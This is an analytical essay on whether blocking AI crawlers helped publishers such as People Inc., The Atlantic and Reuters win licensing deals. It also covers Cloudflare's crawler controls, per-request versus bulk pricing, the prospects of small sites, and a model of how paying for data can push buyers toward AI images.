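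Crawlers with several purposes are a harder problem, because a server can't send Googlebot a page for search and withhold it from training. In July 2026, Cloudflare let customers manage search, agent and training bots separately (*Your site, your rules*, 2026). Chowdhury describes a stricter default planned for domains that joined from 15 September. Cloudflare would block training and agent crawlers on pages with advertising unless the owner objected, and it would apply the strictest rule for any of a mixed crawler's purposes to the whole crawler. A site could therefore have blocked Googlebot from its most profitable pages by default.

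On 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced controls that let a site refuse training and stay in search, under a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. This protects the site's search traffic, but the crawler still receives the page, so the site relies on the crawler's operator to keep its promise not to train on it, as with robots.txt.

### People Inc.'s deals in order

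Supporters of blocking most often cite the case of People Inc. In May 2024, when it was still called Dotdash Meredith, the company announced a licence with OpenAI. Several of its sites, including people.com and allrecipes.com, had disallowed GPTBot in robots.txt and removed the rule around the time of the deal.

In July 2025, the company started using Cloudflare to block AI crawlers that had no licence. Jonathan Roberts, its chief innovation officer, told Press Gazette that it blocked millions of crawling attempts on the first day. He considered this proof that AI companies wanted content they claimed not to need. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because one crawler can make many requests. The Atlantic blocked one crawler that had recrawled its site 564,000 times in a week, according to Briefly's *Inside The Atlantic's AI bot blocking strategy*. A dozen crawlers like that would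 make almost a million requests a day.

Neil Vogel, People Inc.'s chief executive, has said that AI companies came to negotiate after the block. The company said blocking had "brought almost everyone to the table" when it announced a deal with Microsoft in November 2025, Digital Watch reports. Microsoft runs a marketplace where companies pay for the content their AI products use, and its own assistant, Copilot, was the first product to use it. People Inc. called this arrangement "à la carte" and its OpenAI licence "all-you-can-eat". It also has a multi-year licence with Meta.

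Between July and November 2025, People Inc. blocked Microsoft's competitors and other unlicensed crawlers, then signed with Microsoft. That order fits the company's account, but Microsoft was building a marketplace for many publishers and would have wanted a large publisher in it anyway. The Cloudflare block can't explain the OpenAI licence, which was already 14 months old. People Inc.'s switch to an allowlist, which took it from about 2,100 blocked user agents to more than 30,000, can't explain the Microsoft deal, because the switch came afterwards, at the beginning of 2026.

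AI companies may also negotiate without paying. People Inc. reported a 24% rise in licensing revenue when it announced its Microsoft deal. Those results covered the previous quarter, so the deal didn't produce the growth. The figure also doesn't separate AI licences from other licensing.

Both companies benefit from telling the story this way. AI companies have more reason to make People Inc. an offer if they believe their competitors are already negotiating. Cloudflare sells the blocking service and hopes to handle the payments. Weiss and colleagues summarise the year after the change as "Scarcity created leverage", but offer no comparison with publishers that did not block crawlers. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, was more careful in Digiday's *The accidental guardian*, saying that publishers were getting significantly better deals than before but calling the evidence anecdotal.

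Executives at The Atlantic and Condé Nast told Digiday that Cloudflare had given publishers leverage. They know their own negotiations, so their testimony deserves some weight. But both companies signed with OpenAI in 2024, before Cloudflare introduced its new default. Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic's chief executive, conceded that some AI companies "can still get in the windows".

Blocking may help protect a licence a publisher already has. A licensee such as OpenAI gets less for its money if its competitors can take the same articles for free. Digiday noted in July 2025 that licensed AI companies would gain near-exclusive access once a publisher shut out the rest. The publisher could then ask for more when the licence comes up for renewal.

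### Removing the rule after a deal

Some of these deals are visible in publishers' robots.txt files. Liu and colleagues found 484 popular sites that removed explicit restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had announced licences with OpenAI, including Dotdash Meredith, Condé Nast and Stack Exchange. An October 2024 blog post confirmed that The Atlantic and Vox Media removed their restrictions because of licences. One publisher can own dozens of sites, so the 484 removals reflect far fewer separate decisions.

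These removals show that a publisher can stop blocking OpenAI because of a licence, but not that blocking led to the licence, since a publisher that gives OpenAI access would normally remove the rule however the deal came about.

Future, the publisher of TechRadar and Tom's Guide, stopped blocking OpenAI's GPTBot on more than ten of its sites in May 2024 without announcing a deal. It changed nothing else in those sites' robots.txt files. Liu and colleagues considered a private deal possible, but Future's chief executive said in August that the company had no partnership with OpenAI. The two companies announced one in December. They may have been negotiating for months, or OpenAI may have signed with a publisher that had already stopped blocking its crawler.

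The table puts the main steps in order for eight publishers. It includes lawsuits and server-level blocks as well as robots.txt rules.

| Publisher | What happened, in order | How refusal and payment relate |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | Licensed OpenAI (July 2023), later refused its crawlers | Payment came first |
| The New York Times | Refused GPTBot (August 2023), sued OpenAI (December 2023), licensed Amazon (May 2025) | Payment came from a company it had not sued |
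| People Inc. | Refused GPTBot, licensed OpenAI (May 2024) and dropped the rule, blocked unlicensed crawlers (July 2025), licensed Microsoft (November 2025) | Each deal followed a refusal |
| The Atlantic | Refused GPTBot, licensed OpenAI (May 2024), dropped the rule (by October 2024), blocked bots by default (late 2025) | Payment followed a robots.txt refusal, before the default block |
| Condé Nast | Refused GPTBot, licensed OpenAI (August 2024), dropped the rule (by October 2024) | Payment followed a refusal |
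| Future | Refused GPTBot, dropped the rule (May 2024), announced an OpenAI deal (December 2024) | The announced deal came after the refusal ended |
| Reuters | Licensed Microsoft and Meta, then refused bots by default (May 2026) | Payment came before the default refusal |
| Ziff Davis | Refused GPTBot, sued OpenAI (April 2025) | Refusal brought no licence from OpenAI before the lawsuit |

The Associated Press is the clearest case of a publisher being paid without first refusing a crawler. It signed its deal with OpenAI a month before the company published the name GPTBot, so no site could yet refuse that crawler by name. The Reuters case is less clear. A Reuters executive told Digiday that friction from blocking had encouraged licensing talks in the past. Reuters had refused some crawlers by name before May 2026, but says it allowed bots by default until then.

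Other publishers have long blocked AI crawlers and gained little from it. An anonymous executive told Digiday that their company had leaned towards blocking because AI companies took content without payment or attribution. With search traffic no longer growing, the company was considering whether to allow crawlers again for visibility.

### Other reasons an AI company might pay

The eight publishers are a poor sample for judging whether blocking led to payment, because they are all well known and OpenAI might have wanted their content whether or not they blocked. Large publishers are more likely both to block and to get a licence, so blocking can appear to lead to payment even if it has no effect.

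Suppose 80 of 100 large publishers and 100 of 900 small ones block crawlers. Suppose also that 30% of the large publishers and 1% of the small ones get a licence, whether or not they block.

| | Publishers | With a licence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block crawlers | 180 | 25 | 13.9% |
| Don't block | 820 | 14 | 1.7% |

In this invented example, publishers that block are eight times as likely to have a licence, even though blocking doesn't affect whether a publisher gets one. A better test would compare publishers of the same size and type that began blocking at different times. Neither Cloudflare nor People Inc. has published such a comparison.

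Blocking AI crawlers is clearly not enough to get a licence. More than a million Cloudflare customers had used the one-click block by July 2025, and a year later Cloudflare counted a little over 50 agreements in the whole industry since 2023. Even if each agreement covered 100 websites and every one of those sites blocked AI crawlers through Cloudflare, that would be about 5,000 sites, or half a percent of the million. Most of the customers who used the block were probably not seeking a licence, however.

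Who gets a deal depends largely on archive size and brand. Liu and colleagues describe OpenAI's main partners in 2024 as publishers that each controlled more than 40 domains. A single contract with such a company covers a lot of text. A familiar name also makes an AI product's answers look more trustworthy, which is valuable even if the same facts are available elsewhere.

The effects of blocking and lawsuits are hard to separate because the two came at about the same time. Robots.txt refusals surged in late 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI that December, and OpenAI signed licensing deals with a series of publishers between May and August 2024. Either the refusals or the lawsuit could have made OpenAI more willing to pay. The Times licensed its content to Amazon while its case against OpenAI continued, so a lawsuit may also show other companies that a publisher is serious.

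**A wish to avoid legal risk** would lead an AI company to pay publishers that can afford to sue. The OpenAI and Meta licences fit this explanation fairly well, since they include some training and cover everything within the contract's scope. But the legal risk comes partly from blocking, because the American cases suggest that an effective technical barrier makes it legally riskier to take a publisher's articles, even if a determined scraper can get through.

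AI companies would want **current content** even if no publisher refused to let them crawl. Jonathan Roberts says in Digiday's *People Inc.’s Jon Roberts on the AI licensing boom* that a licensed feed is more direct and faster to use than crawling. Some of the money therefore pays for a better service. Demand for current content can't be the whole explanation for People Inc., because its sites publish many recipes, reviews and guides that stay useful for years.

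The order of events suggests that blocking was not the main cause of the early deals, though it may have improved later ones. Weiss and colleagues don't say how many of the 50 agreements came after July 2025 or how much they were worth. Evidence that similar publishers signed few deals before that date and many afterwards would make Cloudflare's claim more convincing. For now, the most plausible reading is that blocking mainly strengthens the position of publishers whose content AI companies already want.

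### What a single page is worth

Most of the money so far has come from bulk licences, which give an AI company broad access to a publisher's content for several years. The Wall Street Journal reported that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, including credits for OpenAI's products. The Journal also reported that Amazon agreed to pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Other publishers may base their expectations on these figures, but News Corp and the Times are among the world's largest publishers.

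Prices for single requests are much less settled. Jonathan Roberts suggests starting from what OpenAI charges its own customers, which he gives as $10 per 1,000 searches, or $25 for premium use. His hypothetical publisher earns $15 for every 1,000 times AI systems read its pages.

That price would be hard to sustain if an AI product reads several pages for each question. At five pages per search, 1,000 searches would cost $75 in publisher payments, three times the premium price. If OpenAI charged $10 for 1,000 searches and passed on half, publishers would share $5 for 5,000 reads, or $1 per 1,000.

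The news site in the earlier traffic example had 25 million visits a week, earned $250,000 from them, and served about 1.1 million pages to AI crawlers. The table shows what it would earn if every crawler paid.

| AI reading | At $1 per 1,000 reads | At $15 per 1,000 reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million pages a week | $1,100 | $16,500 |
| 250 million pages a week (ten times human reading) | $250,000 | $3.75 million |

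At current crawling levels, even the higher price would bring in less than the $17,500 a week the site would lose if blocking cut its traffic by 7%. Jonathan Roberts's argument depends on growth in AI demand for content. He describes a potential future where AI systems need a publisher's content ten times as much as people do, and where even $1 per 1,000 reads would match the site's income from visitors.

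A publisher also can't charge an AI company much more than the company would pay to get the text another way. The founder of Ceramic, an AI search company, told Digiday that competing search services charge between $5 and $14 per 1,000 queries. If their results include a publisher's articles, an AI company can compare that price with the publisher's. This is why People Inc. talks about creating friction for scrapers. Lindsay Van Kirk, its senior vice president of innovation, told Digiday that a block can add two seconds to a scraper's requests or force it to pay for access through home internet connections. Both make scraping more expensive, which lets a publisher charge more.

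Per-request pricing suits frequently updated pages better than archives, because a training crawler needs to copy an article only once. At $15 per 1,000 pages, an archive of a million articles would sell for $15,000, and the buyer could keep using it for years. A bulk licence is better for such an archive because the price can reflect its long-term value.

Another reason Cloudflare began turning Pay Per Crawl into "Pay Per Use" in July 2026, according to Conroy's *Making AI search smarter*, is that the number of fetches is a poor guide to how much AI products use a page. Suppose a publisher charges one cent per fetch. A page fetched once and used in 5,000 answers earns one cent, while an unused page fetched 500 times earns $5. If the publisher charged a tenth of a cent per answer instead, the useful page would earn $5 and the unused page nothing.

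Conroy also estimates that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed. A charge per fetch would discourage this waste, but the publisher's income would fall as crawlers became more efficient. Payment for use avoids that problem but leaves the publisher relying on the buyer or an intermediary to count the uses.

Cloudflare is testing ways to pay publishers for their content with two AI search companies. Ceramic pays when a publisher's content appears in its search results, and You.com lets AI agents buy individual pieces of premium content as they need them. Neither company has nearly the reach of ChatGPT or Google, so a successful test would show that the payment system works, but not that the largest AI companies would use it.

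### Who gets paid?

Most publishers with known deals own many titles, a famous brand or a large specialist archive. Executives at smaller publishers have told Digiday that they struggle to get the attention of large AI companies. An AI company has little reason to negotiate a contract that would earn a site a few hundred dollars a year.

On a site with 10,000 visits a week and the same proportion of AI crawling as the larger site, crawlers would fetch about 440 pages a week. At $15 per 1,000 pages, the site would earn $6.60 a week, or about $340 a year, if every crawler paid. The owner's time spent on a contract could easily be worth more than that, so small sites need standard terms that apply automatically.

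Really Simple Licensing and the Content Monetization Protocols from IAB Tech Lab, an advertising standards body, are standards meant to let sites of any size offer terms to AI companies. Jonathan Roberts says that People Inc. helps to develop these standards because a marketplace has to work for the whole web. He says there is a boom in companies that claim to sell publishers' content but "not yet a boom in the money".

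Chowdhury objects that the systems that can enforce a price depend on an intermediary such as Cloudflare, so a site that runs its own server has only a text file. His alternative, terms.txt, would let any server publish a price for each purpose and refuse unpaid requests. His test version adds less than a millisecond to each request, but AI companies would have to sign their requests and agree to pay. They have little reason to do so for a small site that they can easily replace.

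Travel Lemming, a travel site, argues that small publishers should block anyway, because no site has leverage while it gives its content away and each new block strengthens every site's position. Blocking together is the joint refusal from the bargaining model, and it is just as hard to sustain here.

Some publishers gain from blocking without being paid for content. Reuters says that savings on server costs can almost cover its bill for blocking software, and that its traffic has not fallen. According to Briefly, The Atlantic keeps its OpenAI licence and unblocks other crawlers only if they send it readers or new subscribers. Most AI platforms send it very few of either.

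Publishers that do get paid for a licence may recover only part of what they are losing. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that licensing still depends on individually negotiated contracts and is unlikely to make up fully for lost visits, advertising and affiliate income, even though their company benefits when publishers expect to be paid.

### When payment increases displacement

Paying for data can also give a platform less reason to protect creators' own sales, as in the image marketplace described earlier. In the November 2026 model by Luo and colleagues, this happens through the prices of two creators' images and of the platform's AI-generated images.

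Each creator's style suits some buyers better than others, but the AI can match any buyer's taste if the platform has trained it on both creators' work. The platform sets one price for the creators' images and another for AI images. Creators receive a share of their own sales and have to cover the cost of staying on the platform.

If the platform doesn't pay for data, it keeps the price of creators' images low enough for the weaker creator to cover her costs, so she doesn't leave with her data. If it must share its AI revenue with creators who provide data, her share can cover her costs instead, so the platform raises the price of creators' images and moves buyers to AI.

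The table applies the model's formulas to invented values. The creators' quality is 0.6 and 0.8, they receive half of the relevant revenue, and the AI's quality comes only from what it learns from them. The weaker creator's cost of staying is 0.04.

| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's image | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Price of an AI image | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Buyers choosing the weaker creator | 20% | 0% |
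| Buyers choosing the stronger creator | 40% | 5% |
| Buyers choosing AI | 40% | 95% |
| Weaker creator's income | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Stronger creator's income | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Platform's profit | 0.40 | 0.35 |

More buyers choose the AI in the second column because creators' images cost more, although the AI is no better or cheaper. Both creators earn more, but the weaker one no longer sells any images. Buyers are worse off because they either pay more for creators' images or switch to AI images priced at the most they are willing to pay. With these values, the platform earns less, so it would pay for data only if it had to.

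The result depends on the strong assumptions that the platform's AI can't earn anything without the creators' data and that the platform controls the price of their work. Luo and colleagues find that the effect survives if buyers need moderate effort to get what they want from the AI, but demand for creators' work can return if prompting takes enough effort. Paying creators according to their contribution, instead of equally, can also fail to keep a creator whose data adds little.

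A publisher usually sets its own subscription price, and OpenAI doesn't control how people reach the publisher's site. Google is more like the platform in the model, because it sends publishers many of their readers and also answers questions itself. If Google had to send publishers visits to keep them, a licence fee could weaken its reason to send those visits. At present, Google is under less pressure than the model's platform, because a publisher that leaves can't withdraw the copies Google already has.
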